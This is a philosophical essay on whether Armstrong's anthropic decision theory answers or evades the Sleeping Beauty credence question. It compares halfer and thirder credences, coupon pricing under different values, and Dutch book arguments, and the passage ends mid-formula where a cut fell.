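# Does anthropic decision theory evade the Sleeping Beauty credence question?

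## The Sleeping Beauty puzzle and its two standard answers

The Sleeping Beauty problem is about how confident a person should be that a coin landed Heads when she has just woken up and cannot tell whether she has already woken once. Stuart Armstrong uses anthropic decision theory, which he first posted in 2011, to work out which bets she should accept without giving that confidence a number. The question is whether this solves the puzzle or evades it.

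"Anthropic" reasoning, which philosophers also call self-locating, here means reasoning about which observer one is, what time it is, and what one's own existence or awakening is evidence for. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, starts with the example of a planet that supports life. Nobody could ask questions on a planet unable to support life, so the fact that ours does is less informative to us than it would be to an outsider.

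### The experiment

On Sunday, researchers explain the procedure to Beauty and put her to sleep. They toss a fair coin. On Monday they wake her, however the coin landed, and later put her back to sleep. If the coin landed Heads, she sleeps until the experiment ends. If it landed Tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. The two awakenings feel exactly alike, and nobody tells her the day. So when Beauty wakes, she knows the procedure and that the coin was fair, but she does not know how it landed or whether it is Monday or Tuesday.

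*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) made the puzzle famous. Elga describes the set-up and then asks, of the moment of waking, "to what degree ought you believe" that the coin landed Heads. He is asking for a credence, which is a degree of belief given as a number from 0 to 1. A credence of 1 is complete certainty that a claim is true, 0 is complete certainty that it is false, and 0.5 is neutrality (Peterson 2019, *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*). Elga points out that the drug isn't essential to the puzzle, so long as Beauty believes that the set-up is as he describes.

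In Elga's version no money changes hands and Beauty has nothing to choose, although the puzzle came from decision theory. Elga took it from an example in a 1997 paper by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein on decisions with imperfect recall. He remarks that his own argument, unlike an earlier one for the same answer, does not depend on betting. Later writers mostly kept his wording. Judging by PhilPeople's *Survey questions*, philosophers polled in 2020 chose between one-half and one-third for her "credence in heads on waking". People who answer 1/2 are called halfers, and people who answer 1/3 are called thirders.

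The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a related version without sleep in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. In an otherwise empty world, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin and creates either one person or two, each alone in a dark room. Armstrong labels the one-person outcome Heads, to match Beauty's single awakening, while Bostrom labels it Tails. Two people in two rooms replace one person on two days. But the incubator case has no Sunday, so there is no earlier self whose credence of 1/2 could carry over.

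### The argument for one half

On Sunday, Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2, because she knows the coin is fair. She also knows that she will wake at least once, however the coin lands. When she wakes, she learns nothing she did not expect, so she has no reason to change her credence, and it should still be 1/2.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) generalizes this. Under SSA, you keep the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, then treat yourself as a random observer within the actual one. A world's ordinary probability, which Armstrong calls its non-anthropic probability, is the one an outsider would assign without using their own existence as evidence. For Heads it is 1/2. In Beauty's case, each awakening counts as an observer.

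The Heads world has probability 1/2 and contains a single awakening, so Heads-and-Monday gets the whole 1/2. The Tails world also has probability 1/2, but it contains two awakenings that Beauty cannot tell apart, so Tails-and-Monday and Tails-and-Tuesday get 1/4 each. Her credence that it is Monday is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

Now suppose that someone tells her it is Monday. She strikes out Tails-and-Tuesday and rescales what is left:

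P(Heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

A credence of two-thirds is uncomfortable here. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until Monday night to toss it. Beauty would then know that it was Monday and that the fair coin had not yet been tossed, but she would still be two-thirds confident that it would land Heads. David Lewis, the best-known halfer, accepted this result. Winkler (2017), in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, a survey for mathematicians, calls it a hard position to maintain, and it is difficult to disagree.

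### The argument for one third

Thirders begin from the awakenings. Beauty might be in any of three situations: Monday after Heads, Monday after Tails, or Tuesday after Tails. She cannot tell them apart, and the coin landed Heads in only one of them.

Under the corresponding rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat yourself as a random member of all the observers you might be, across possible worlds. Each of the three awakenings occurs in a world to which an outsider gives probability 1/2, so each gets a weight of 1/2. Dividing each weight by their total, 3/2, gives 1/3. Only one of the three awakenings occurs under Heads, so Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/3. If she then learns that it is Monday, two equally likely possibilities remain and her credence in Heads becomes (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2, as one would expect for a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet.

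Elga reaches 1/3 without any general assumption about observers. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed Tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, so her credences in the two Tails awakenings must be equal. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in Heads should be 1/2, because the coin might not have been tossed yet, so her credences in the two Monday awakenings must also be equal. All three credences are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3.

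A drawback of this answer is that Beauty seems to change her mind for no reason. She goes to sleep with credence 1/2 in Heads, fully expecting to wake with credence 1/3, and Elga grants that she learns nothing in between that rules out any way the world might be. He explains the change by arguing that her position in time has become relevant to the coin. On Sunday she knew what day it was, and the day had no bearing on the coin. On waking she has credence 2/3 that it is Monday, in which case Heads has an even chance, and 1/3 that it is Tuesday, in which case Heads is impossible. Her credence in Heads is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

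Other thirders think Beauty does learn something, namely that she is awake now. Peterson illustrates this with a version in which the researchers wake her a hundred times after Tails instead of twice, so that "I'm awake now" looks like rather good evidence for Tails. Halfers reply that she was certain all along that she would have that thought at some point. The longer experiment makes both answers harder to accept. With SIA, Beauty wakes with credence 1/101 in Heads, although she went to sleep undecided and knew this would happen. With SSA, she wakes with credence 1/2 in Heads but raises it to 100/101 on hearing that it is the first day, so she is almost certain, before anyone tosses the fair coin, that it will land Heads.

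For the ordinary two-day experiment, the figures are these:

| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, on waking | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Heads, after learning that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Many people want to answer 1/2 in both of the bottom rows. Armstrong notes that each answer is intuitive but that the usual rule for updating on new information makes them incompatible. Bostrom's version of the incubator shows why. The occupant of the first room has a black beard, and the occupant of the second room, if there is one, has a white beard. When the lights come on, seeing a white beard would prove that the machine had made two people, so seeing a black beard must count at least slightly in favour of one. A black beard raises credence in the one-person outcome from 1/2 to 2/3 with SSA, and from 1/3 to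 1/2 with SIA. Learning that it is Monday has the same effect in Beauty's case. Monday was certain given Heads and less than certain given Tails, so learning it must raise her credence in Heads, whatever it was before. Philosophers called double-halfers keep 1/2 in both places and give up the usual updating rule, and Winkler lists several proposals for how they might do so.

Winkler counted around a hundred articles on the problem and judged that the thirder position had become the dominant view. The debate has continued, and Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, offers another argument for 1/3 that is meant to settle it.

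### Counting runs and counting awakenings

Repeating the experiment does not settle the matter, because Heads accounts for about half of the runs but only about a third of the awakenings. In 1,000 runs, the coin lands Heads about 500 times, which produces about 500 awakenings, and Tails about 500 times, which produces about 1,000.

Both sides accept these numbers. Thirders say that Beauty's credence should match the share of awakenings, because she is in the middle of an awakening. Halfers say that it should match the share of runs, because the question is about a coin, and asking her twice after Tails does not change how often the coin lands Tails. Suppose that Beauty guesses "Tails" every time she wakes. She is right at 1,000 of the 1,500 awakenings, but in only 500 of the 1,000 runs. Armstrong concludes that long-run frequency, usually the easiest way to establish a probability, does not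 settle the question here. He finds the same problem with calibration. A person who gives something a credence of 1/2 should expect to be wrong half the time, but this could mean half of the times she makes the estimate or half of the experiments, and in Beauty's case these give different answers.

Winkler thinks that the halfer's way of counting loses some of its appeal when the question is how confident Beauty should be that it is Tuesday, rather than how the coin landed. Of the 1,500 awakenings, 500 fall on a Tuesday, so the thirder answers 1/3. The halfer answers 1/4, by taking the proportion of awakenings in each run that fall on a Tuesday (zero after Heads, one half after Tails) and averaging over the runs. This matches neither the share of all awakenings that fall on a Tuesday nor the share of runs that include a Tuesday awakening, which is 1/2. The procedure is consistent, and it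 is what SSA amounts to, but it seems a less natural way to count. Naturalness is weak evidence, though, and a halfer who cares about the coin may not be much moved by it.

### Bets, and what Beauty does at her other awakening

Another familiar way to find out what someone believes is to offer a bet. A person whose credence in a claim is 1/2 should accept a bet on it that returns at least twice the stake, and a person whose credence is 1/3 should accept only if it returns at least three times the stake. Some writers even define degrees of belief by the bets a person would accept. Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, need only the weaker claim that a credence makes certain bets reasonable, other things being equal.

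Philosophers have also long used the link as a test of rationality. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in Heads and 0.6 in Tails for the same toss. By her own credences, she should pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands Heads, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it lands Tails. She spends $1.20 and gets back a dollar, however the coin lands. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, which an agent accepts one by one and which together guarantee a loss. Many philosophers take openness to a Dutch book as a sign that something is wrong with the agent's beliefs.

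This test is harder to apply to Beauty. If the researchers offer her a bet every time she wakes, she faces one bet after Heads and two after Tails. If she bets $10 on Heads at even odds each time, she gains $10 if the coin landed Heads and loses $20 if it landed Tails. She would do well to refuse, but her refusal does not reveal her credence. She might think Heads is less likely than Tails, or she might think they are equally likely and refuse because she would lose the bet twice after Tails. Bradley and Leitgeb attribute the problem to a correlation between the coin's outcome and the existence of the bet, which Beauty cannot detect when she wakes.

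What she should do also depends on how she thinks about her other awakening. She has the same mind and the same information on both days, so she can be almost sure that if she wakes twice, she makes the same decision both times. The two main schools of decision theory disagree about whether she should take this into account.

In causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers only what her act causes. Beauty's choice on Monday does not cause her choice on Tuesday, because the drug erases her memory of it, and her choice on Tuesday does not cause anything on Monday. A Beauty who follows CDT therefore considers only her current bet. In evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent considers what her act is evidence for. If Beauty accepts the bet now, that is strong evidence that she accepts it at her other awakening too. A Beauty who follows EDT therefore assumes that she chooses the same way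 on both days, and counts two bets if the coin landed Tails.

Winkler illustrates the difference with identical twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two separated prisoners each do better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both inform. The twins do not much care about each other, but they have always made the same decisions in the same situations. If they follow EDT, each keeps quiet, reasoning that the other will probably do the same. If they follow CDT, both inform and end up worse off.

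So a bet that Beauty accepts reflects both her credence and how she treats the other awakening, and an onlooker who sees only the bet cannot separate the two. Armstrong responds by leaving out the credence and determining her choice from the outsider's probability of 1/2, what she values, and the link between her decisions.

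## How anthropic decision theory prices Beauty's bets

Under anthropic decision theory (ADT), Beauty chooses the option with the highest expected value, as if she controlled all her linked decisions at once. Decisions are linked when they cannot differ because the agents making them are identical, as with two copies of a person or one person at two awakenings.

The expected values use the outsider's probability of 1/2 for Heads rather than Beauty's credence on waking. Halfers also give Heads 1/2 on waking, but thirders can use the outsider's probability too, since they agree that an outsider would give Heads 1/2.

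### Pricing the coupon

Armstrong turns the puzzle into a decision by having the researchers offer Beauty a coupon every time she wakes. The coupon pays £1 if the coin landed Tails, and she has to decide the most she would pay for it. He assumes that each extra pound is worth as much to her as the last.

Suppose that Beauty wants money only for some cause outside herself. The cause need not be a nice one, and Armstrong's examples are hugging sick orphans and drowning cute kittens. If she pays £x whenever she wakes, she loses x after Heads. After Tails she buys two coupons and gains 1 − x on each. Her expected gain is

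1/2 · 2(1 − x) − 1/2 · x = 1 − 3x/2,

which is zero when x = 2/3. This is her indifference price. At 60p the orphans gain 10p per experiment on average, and at 70p they lose 5p. She bets at two to one on Tails, as SIA would suggest, but only because she buys two coupons after Tails. She can regard the coin as perfectly fair throughout.

Beauty could do this calculation on Sunday, but it is less obvious that she should still follow it when she wakes. Armstrong relies here on a principle he calls anthropic diachronic consistency. Roughly, an agent whose preferences stay the same can commit in advance to a later decision, and her later self will carry it out. Otherwise, a trader who foresaw her change of mind could sell her something now and buy it back for less later.

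This principle is stronger than it looks. A Beauty who has credence 1/2 in Heads and follows CDT considers only the coupon in front of her. When she wakes, she refuses to pay 60p for it, although on Sunday she would have paid something to make her later self accept. Armstrong's principle rules her out as inconsistent. Her defenders could reply that she reasons well on each day and that the drug causes the poor result.

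The incubator raises a further difficulty, because nobody exists before the toss to make a plan. Armstrong addresses this with the principle of irrelevant outside details. Under this principle, people should decide alike in two problems that differ only in what happens while none of them exists, provided they do not care about the difference. So one can imagine an earlier Beauty who makes a plan and ceases to exist before the machine creates anyone, and the people it creates should follow her plan. Armstrong acknowledged in 2011 that some readers would find an assumption of this kind too strong, because one dispute in anthropic reasoning is whether extra copies make a difference.

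### Adding up and averaging

A Beauty who cares about the welfare of her copies, and adds up their gains, also pays up to £2/3. If she cares about their average gain instead, the second coupon no longer counts double. Each copy gains 1 − x after Tails, so the average gain is also 1 − x, and the calculation becomes

1/2 · (1 − x) − 1/2 · x = 1/2 − x.

She pays at most £1/2, as SSA would suggest.

Averaging one woman's gains and losses across Monday and Tuesday seems odd. Armstrong makes it more natural by supposing that Beauty's gains and losses are in chocolate, which she eats at once, and that she cares only about remembering the pleasure a week later. After Tails, the drug erases her memory of Monday's chocolate, so she remembers one day's chocolate however the coin landed.

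The average utilitarian's price also depends on whom she includes in the average. Suppose that there are Ω other people in the world, whom the bet does not affect. After Heads, a loss of x is spread over 1 + Ω people. After Tails, a total gain of 2(1 − x) is spread over 2 + Ω people. She is indifferent when

x/(1 + Ω) = 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω), which gives x = 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω).

With no outsiders the price is 1/2, with one it is 4/7 (about 57p), and with ten it is about 65p. It approaches 2/3 as Ω grows, because one extra person hardly changes the size of a large population, so averaging works almost like adding. Similarly, SSA's answers move towards SIA's as one counts more people as observers like oneself. But SSA does not specify whom to count, whereas for an ADT agent that depends on whom she cares about, so her price stays at 1/2 if she averages only over her copies.

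### Selfish Beauties

Selfish copies have conflicting aims, so they have no common plan to be consistent with. *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (Armstrong 2011) avoids this problem by comparing a selfish Beauty with one who averages. Each loses x after Heads and gains 1 − x after Tails. Armstrong concludes that they should pay the same price, £1/2, and turns the reasoning into a principle. Under the corresponding principle in the 2017 paper, called "irrelevant inside details", agents should choose alike in any two situations that have the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions and the same value to each agent for each of those decisions.

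A follower of CDT can reject this principle because she does not accept that her choice settles what her copy does. She therefore has no reason to compare situations by the outcomes of linked decisions. Manfred, a commenter on the 2011 post, found a different problem by adding a second coin toss, so that there is one person after Heads-Heads, nobody after Heads-Tails, and one person after each of the two Tails results. There are still three possible people with the same payoffs as before, but the two Tails people are now in separate worlds, each alone. An average utilitarian now pays £2/3. Armstrong responded by tightening the principle to require that the two situations contain the same worlds with the same number of people in each. That deals with the counterexample, but it is not obvious why a selfish person should care whether her counterpart is in the next room or in a different possible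 world.

Beluga, a pseudonymous writer, argued in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* that selfish people should pay £2/3 after all. In the argument, a gnome waits in each of the incubator's two cells before the toss and takes on the goals of any human who appears in its cell. A human is twice as likely to appear in a given cell after Tails as after Heads, so a gnome that sees one should give Tails a probability of 2/3 by ordinary updating and advise paying up to £2/3. Armstrong objected that adding agents to an anthropic problem can change it, even if nobody cares about them. A similar worry applies to his own use of an earlier Beauty. But he came to see that the argument did not need the gnomes. A selfish person and an average utilitarian agree about worlds in which they exist, but can disagree about worlds in which they do not.

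In the 2017 paper he therefore distinguishes two kinds of selfishness, using an incubator that can create Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. After Tails it creates both. After Heads it creates only one, and each is equally likely. The two women have the same thoughts and do not know which of them they are. Beauty's gains from buying the coupon are these:

| World | Probability | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
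|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

A physically selfish Beauty cares about one particular body, so if only Snow White exists, the coupon costs Beauty nothing. Her expected gain is 1/2 − 3x/4, so she pays up to £2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whoever has her mind, so if only Snow White exists, Snow White's loss counts as hers. Her expected gain is 1/2 − x, so she pays up to £1/2.

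We can't tell from everyday selfishness which of these to choose, because a person's body and mind normally stay together. A teleporter that scans you, builds a copy elsewhere and destroys the original would separate them. A psychologically selfish person would happily step in, but a physically selfish one might not.

So there are five kinds of Beauty:

| What Beauty cares about | Highest price for the coupon |
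|---|---|
| A cause outside herself | £2/3 |
| The total welfare of her copies | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | £1/2 |
| Her own body | £2/3 |
| Whoever has her mind | £1/2 |

The price Beauty would pay for the coupon depends on her values. Armstrong describes a Sleeping Anti-Beauty, whose two copies after Tails hate each other, so each counts the other's gain as her own loss. If one copy bought the coupon, both would, and their gains would cancel, so she would pay nothing for it.

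### Agents who are not identical

The coupon calculations assume that the agents are exactly alike. Armstrong extends the theory to agents who are merely similar by using self-confirming linkings. A linking is a hypothesis about how several agents' decisions are related. It is self-confirming if it turns out to be true when all the agents believe it and each chooses what is best on that assumption.

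In his 2011 example, one of the two Beauties in the Tails world dislikes buying a coupon as much as losing 5p. Both otherwise care about the same cause. Suppose they assume that they will choose alike. At a price of 60p, the Beauty who doesn't mind trading expects a gain of 10p from buying, and the other expects a gain of 5p. Both buy, so the assumption was true. At 66p, the first expects to gain 1p and the other to lose 4p. One would buy and the other would refuse, which contradicts the assumption, so they should drop it.

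More than one linking may be self-confirming. CDT has its own self-confirming linking, but in many situations another linking would leave everybody better off. There may be no linking that all the agents prefer, however, and Armstrong leaves open how they would negotiate.

ADT is closely related to updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai devised partly to deal with anthropic problems. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best across all the possible worlds her decision affects, and does not revise their probabilities based on later observations. According to *another attempt to explain udt*, an agent who wakes without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday can act as if it were both until she learns which it is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, instead keep CDT and look for reasonable self-locating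 beliefs under which it recommends the policy that was best in advance.

Armstrong does not present the full theory as the normative ideal, and his principles do not support all of it. They support the coupon prices for identical Beauties, but someone could accept those prices without accepting everything ADT recommends for agents who differ.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai raised his objection in 2011, when Armstrong was presenting the theory on the forum Less Wrong and had only one kind of selfish Beauty. Suppose the incubator has created her, and someone tells her that she is in Room 1, which has an occupant however the coin lands. The 2011 reasoning suggests she should pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on Heads, since at a price of $x the occupant of Room 1 gains $(1 − x) on Heads and loses $x on Tails. But she would also have paid 50 cents before she knew her room. Wei Dai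 pointed out that somebody could use these two prices to take money from her with certainty.

Before Beauty learns her room, a bookmaker sells her the Heads ticket for 50 cents. He also sells her, for 12.5 cents, a ticket that pays 50 cents if she is in Room 2. The second price seems fair to her, because Tails has probability 1/2 and puts one of the two copies in Room 2. Then he tells her the room. If it is Room 1, he buys the Heads ticket back for 50 cents, and the Room 2 ticket is worthless. If it is Room 2, the Heads ticket is worthless, and the Room 2 ticket pays 50 cents. Either way, she has paid 62.5 cents and received 50.

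Armstrong replied that telling a selfish Beauty her room changes what she values as well as what she knows. Before she hears, she might be either of the Tails copies, so a promise to buy the ticket if she turns out to be in Room 1 costs her only x/2 on average after Tails. Leaving out the common factor of 1/2, her expected gain is

(1 − x) − x/2 = 1 − 3x/2,

and she would commit herself to paying up to 2/3 of a dollar. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she no longer cares about the occupant of Room 2. The sum becomes (1 − x) − x, and she wants to pay only 1/2. If she keeps her commitment, she will not sell the Heads ticket back for 50 cents, and the bookmaker's scheme fails. If she breaks it, Armstrong conceded, she may be open to a money pump.

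This explains how the problem arises, but not which price a selfish Beauty should pay. In the 2011 paper, Armstrong counts commitments among an agent's decisions, which favours 2/3. But he doubts whether people must honour commitments they made before they knew who they were, if nobody is around to exploit the inconsistency.

Wei Dai argued the point further with a case that involves no copying. Someone takes 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them the true result and tells the other one the opposite. You hear "heads". You should surely pay up to about 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on Heads. Armstrong said that his theory gave the same price, because an average utilitarian who counts all 100 people would pay that much. Wei Dai answered that the comparison with selfishness required averaging only over the people who might be you, namely those who heard "heads". If the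 ticket costs x dollars, that average is 1 − x when the coin landed Heads and −x when it landed Tails, so the most you should pay falls to 50 cents. Armstrong's preliminary answer was that the calculation should also reflect how much more likely people are to hear "heads" when the coin landed Heads. That seems right, but the 2011 principle included no rule for doing this.

The 2017 paper does not return to Room 1, but its two kinds of selfishness can be applied there, and physical selfishness answers the objection. Suppose Beauty and Snow White are equally likely to occupy either room after Tails. Before Beauty learns her room, there are three equally likely cases in which she exists, and the coin landed Heads in one of them, so she pays 1/3 of a dollar for the Heads ticket. Once she learns she is in Room 1, two cases remain, and she pays 1/2. She would have committed to the same price in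 advance, because the other cases cost her nothing, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. She also pays 99 cents in the street example, because she is one particular person who exists however the coin lands and is far more likely to hear "heads" if it is true.

Psychological selfishness does not reliably protect Beauty from the bookmaker. If she still gives weight to the occupant of Room 2 after learning that she is in Room 1, she pays 2/3 and the bookmaker cannot exploit her, but this is a strange kind of selfishness. If she stops, she pays 1/2 and loses money on the original trades. The commenter lackofcheese gave an even odder example in a comment on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, in which the single Heads person is equally likely to be in either cell. Someone using SSA reasoning first offers 1/2 for a ticket on Tails, but can know in advance that she will raise her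 offer to 2/3 when she learns which cell she is in, whichever it is.

Physical selfishness, which is concern for a particular body, does better because it can be stated without the word "me" and stays the same whatever she learns about her room. Wei Dai still regards the general problem as unsolved. His list of open questions in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* begins with indexical values, which are defined by reference to oneself. He says that they are not reflectively consistent, so an agent who has them may want to change them on reflection.

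## Whether identical bets make the credence irrelevant

When Armstrong posted his theory on Less Wrong in 2011, a commenter pointed out that the Sleeping Beauty problem is about a degree of belief, not a decision. Had Armstrong solved the problem, or did he just think it unimportant once he had worked out the decisions?

Armstrong's 2011 abstract invited the question by saying that he "sets out to solve the Sleeping Beauty problem". By 2017 he sets out to resolve how agents "ought to act" in it, a narrower aim that describes the theory better. In 2011, though, he did not concede the point. He replied that agents with different odds can reach the same decision in all anthropic situations, so it is an error to talk about the "real" odds.

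Armstrong replied that there is nothing for Beauty to be correct about on waking, because her credence would never affect what she does. ADT does not depend on so strong a claim. It could price the coupon from the outsider's probability of 1/2 even if there were a correct credence for her to have.

### Two routes to the same price

Armstrong illustrates the point with a vote. Suppose a policy is adopted only if all of Beauty's copies vote for it. If there are two copies, each could regard herself as responsible for half of the result, or for all of it, since the policy would fail if she voted against it. Armstrong associates divided responsibility with CDT and total responsibility with EDT.

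Someone who uses SIA and divides responsibility gives the Tails world double weight but halves the effect of her choice there, so she reaches the same decision as someone who uses SSA and takes total responsibility, who makes neither adjustment. Armstrong compares their credences to slogans. If one person shouts for the revolution and another for the king, we expect them to act differently at some point, and if they never do, their claims are empty.

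The £1 Tails coupon shows how far this goes. If Beauty adds up her gains, she could have either credence and follow either decision theory, which gives four combinations:

| Beauty | Expected gain from paying £x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer, CDT | 1/2 · (1 − x) − 1/2 · x | £1/2 |
| Thirder, CDT | 2/3 · (1 − x) − 1/3 · x | £2/3 |
| Halfer, EDT | 1/2 · 2(1 − x) − 1/2 · x | £2/3 |
| Thirder, EDT | 2/3 · 2(1 − x) − 1/3 · x | £4/5 |

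The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer both pay up to 67p, which is also the ADT price, so an onlooker could not tell Beauty's credence from that price alone. Among the four pairings of CDT or EDT with a credence, only a halfer stops at 50p and only a thirder goes up to 80p, so those prices do reveal her credence. Even at 67p, we could work it out if we knew which decision theory she followed.

Someone on Less Wrong similarly argued that if you know how much a rational agent values a bet and each of its outcomes, you can calculate her probability. Armstrong answered that you also need to know what she thinks her decision does, in particular whether it makes her copies do the same. He said that with some assumptions and a lot of observation, you can separate out her utilities, but in anthropic situations you can't generally separate her probabilities from the impact of her decision.

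The response was that ordinary choices also never reveal probabilities without some assumption about utilities. A man who refuses to bet on a horse may doubt that it will win, or he may dislike gambling. To find out which, you have to ask him or work out what he ought to believe, but the ambiguity doesn't mean he has no opinion about the horse's chances.

The commenter seems to have the stronger argument. We can even separate Beauty's decision theory from her credence, which Armstrong thought impossible, by watching her play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical twin. Her choice suggests which decision theory she follows, and her coupon price then reveals her credence. She might treat a twin differently from her Tuesday self, but she would need a reason to.

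### Telling Beauty that it is Monday

The two Beauties who would both pay up to 67p also agree only because they don't know the day. Suppose the researchers tell Beauty it is Monday, offer her one Tails coupon, and offer nothing on Tuesday. With only one coupon, CDT and EDT agree. A halfer who uses SSA now has credence 2/3 in Heads, so she would pay at most 33p. A thirder now has credence 1/2 in Heads, so she would pay up to 50p. At 40p, only the thirder would buy the coupon.

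Armstrong's 2011 reply covers this case with a qualification that both agents have "implicit precommitments". If each Beauty decides on Sunday what she will pay on Monday, both choose 50p, because on Sunday both give Heads 1/2 and expect to buy one coupon however the coin lands. This restores the match, but only because the halfer pays the 50p she committed to on Sunday for a coupon she believes on Monday is worth 33p. Her choice is hard to describe without mentioning her credence.

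She does have a reason to keep her commitment. If she buys a Tails coupon for 50p on Sunday and sells it for 34p on Monday, she loses 16p whatever happens. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, credits Kai Draper and Joel Pust with a Dutch book that also starts by telling Beauty it is Monday. It works against some halfers whether they follow CDT or EDT. Double-halfers escape it because they keep credence 1/2 after learning the day. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, recommends that halfers do this. The Monday test is therefore a problem for halfers like Lewis, who update in the usual way. But SSA, the assumption Armstrong pairs with total responsibility, gives the same result as Lewis's view.

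### What the Dutch books establish

In 2017, Armstrong claimed more broadly that none of the usual ways of giving a probability a meaning, including frequencies, calibration and Dutch books, picks out one credence for Beauty. Much of the philosophical work on Dutch books supports him on that method, though it also shows what else one would need to know to choose a credence.

Christopher Hitchcock proposed the best-known Dutch book against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for $15 that pays $30 on Tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket for $10 that pays $20 on Heads. A halfer who considers one bet at a time thinks each one is fair, so a few extra cents would persuade her to accept them. She loses $5 however the coin lands, because on Heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on Tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice.

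Hitchcock has the bookmaker go to sleep and wake up under the same procedure as Beauty, so that he never knows more than she does. Briggs shows why this matters with a scheme that Joseph Halpern aimed at thirders. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on Heads. On Monday, she pays $20 for one that pays $30 on Tails. If the bookmaker stays away on Tuesday, she loses $5 however the coin lands. But if she knows that he will stay away, she can infer from his offer that it is Monday, so her credence in Tails drops to 1/2 and she refuses the second ticket. If he comes on both days, she makes $5 after Tails.

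Hitchcock's own Dutch book has a different limitation, which Frank Arntzenius had anticipated in 2002. It works only if the halfer follows CDT. An EDT halfer counts the waking bet twice if the coin lands Tails, so she turns it down. Briggs adds a Dutch book against a thirder who follows EDT. On Sunday she bets $15 on Heads at even odds, and at each awakening she takes a bet that loses $20 on Heads and wins $5 on Tails. She thinks the waking bet is fair, because 2/3 · 10 − 1/3 · 20 = 0. She too loses $5 overall however the coin lands.

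Briggs then proves that the other two combinations, CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing, protect Beauty from Dutch books. Suppose an outsider assigns probability p to a world where Beauty wakes n times and gains g from each bet. A CDT thirder gives that world a credence proportional to p · n and counts a gain of g. An EDT halfer gives it credence p and counts a gain of n · g. Either way, she accepts the bet if the sum of p · n · g over all the worlds is positive. The proof compares an agent who bets this way with an imaginary agent who bets only once in each world.

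This proves Armstrong's equivalence, but Briggs concludes from it that Beauty should be a thirder if CDT is correct and a halfer if EDT is correct. On this view, there may well be a right credence, but we have to settle which decision theory is correct to find it. Armstrong, by contrast, keeps the product p · n · g and treats it as arbitrary whether n belongs to the credence or to the stakes. The proof is compatible with both views.

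It also assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer describes a case in which she doesn't. Beauty wakes on both days, and only the colour of her room varies. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. If she wakes in a white room, three of the four possible sequences remain, and halfers and thirders agree that each has probability 1/3. In two of them, the room on the other day is black.

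Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for $20 that pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a ticket for $24 that pays $33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she always buys, she loses $2 in every case. A Beauty who follows CDT values the second ticket at 2/3 · 33 = $22 and refuses it. A Beauty who follows EDT assumes that she would make the same choice in a white room as in a black one. She expects to gain 2/3 · 18 − 1/3 · 24 = $4, so she buys.

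So the CDT thirder and the EDT halfer can bet differently even when they have the same credences. Conitzer blames EDT. When Beauty wakes in a white room, she rules out the sequence in which buying in a black room would lose her money, but she still counts the sequences in which it would make her money. She could escape by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible, because if we see someone treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right as well. A plan made in advance would avoid the loss, since always buying the $24 ticket loses $3 on average. As in the Monday case, Armstrong needs the commitment to make his agents act alike.

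*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang 2026) nevertheless relies on EDT to defend halfing. Zhang argues that CDT suits cases where the other relevant facts are already fixed, whereas on Monday Beauty has yet to make her Tuesday choice. But the drug puts that choice beyond her control as well. Zhang also says a CDT halfer who knew about Hitchcock's bets would refuse to join the experiment, so her loss is not certain. That seems to concede the point, because she would refuse in order to avoid her own later choices. Zhang's halfer also has credence 2/3 in Heads on learning that it is Monday, so she is still open to the Monday Dutch book, which works against EDT too.

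Thirders can also argue from betting without assuming that Beauty wants the highest expected winnings. Suppose that she wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many experiments, and that each time she wakes she bets a fraction f of it on Tails at even odds. Her average growth per experiment is

1/2 · log(1 − f) + 1/2 · 2 log(1 + f),

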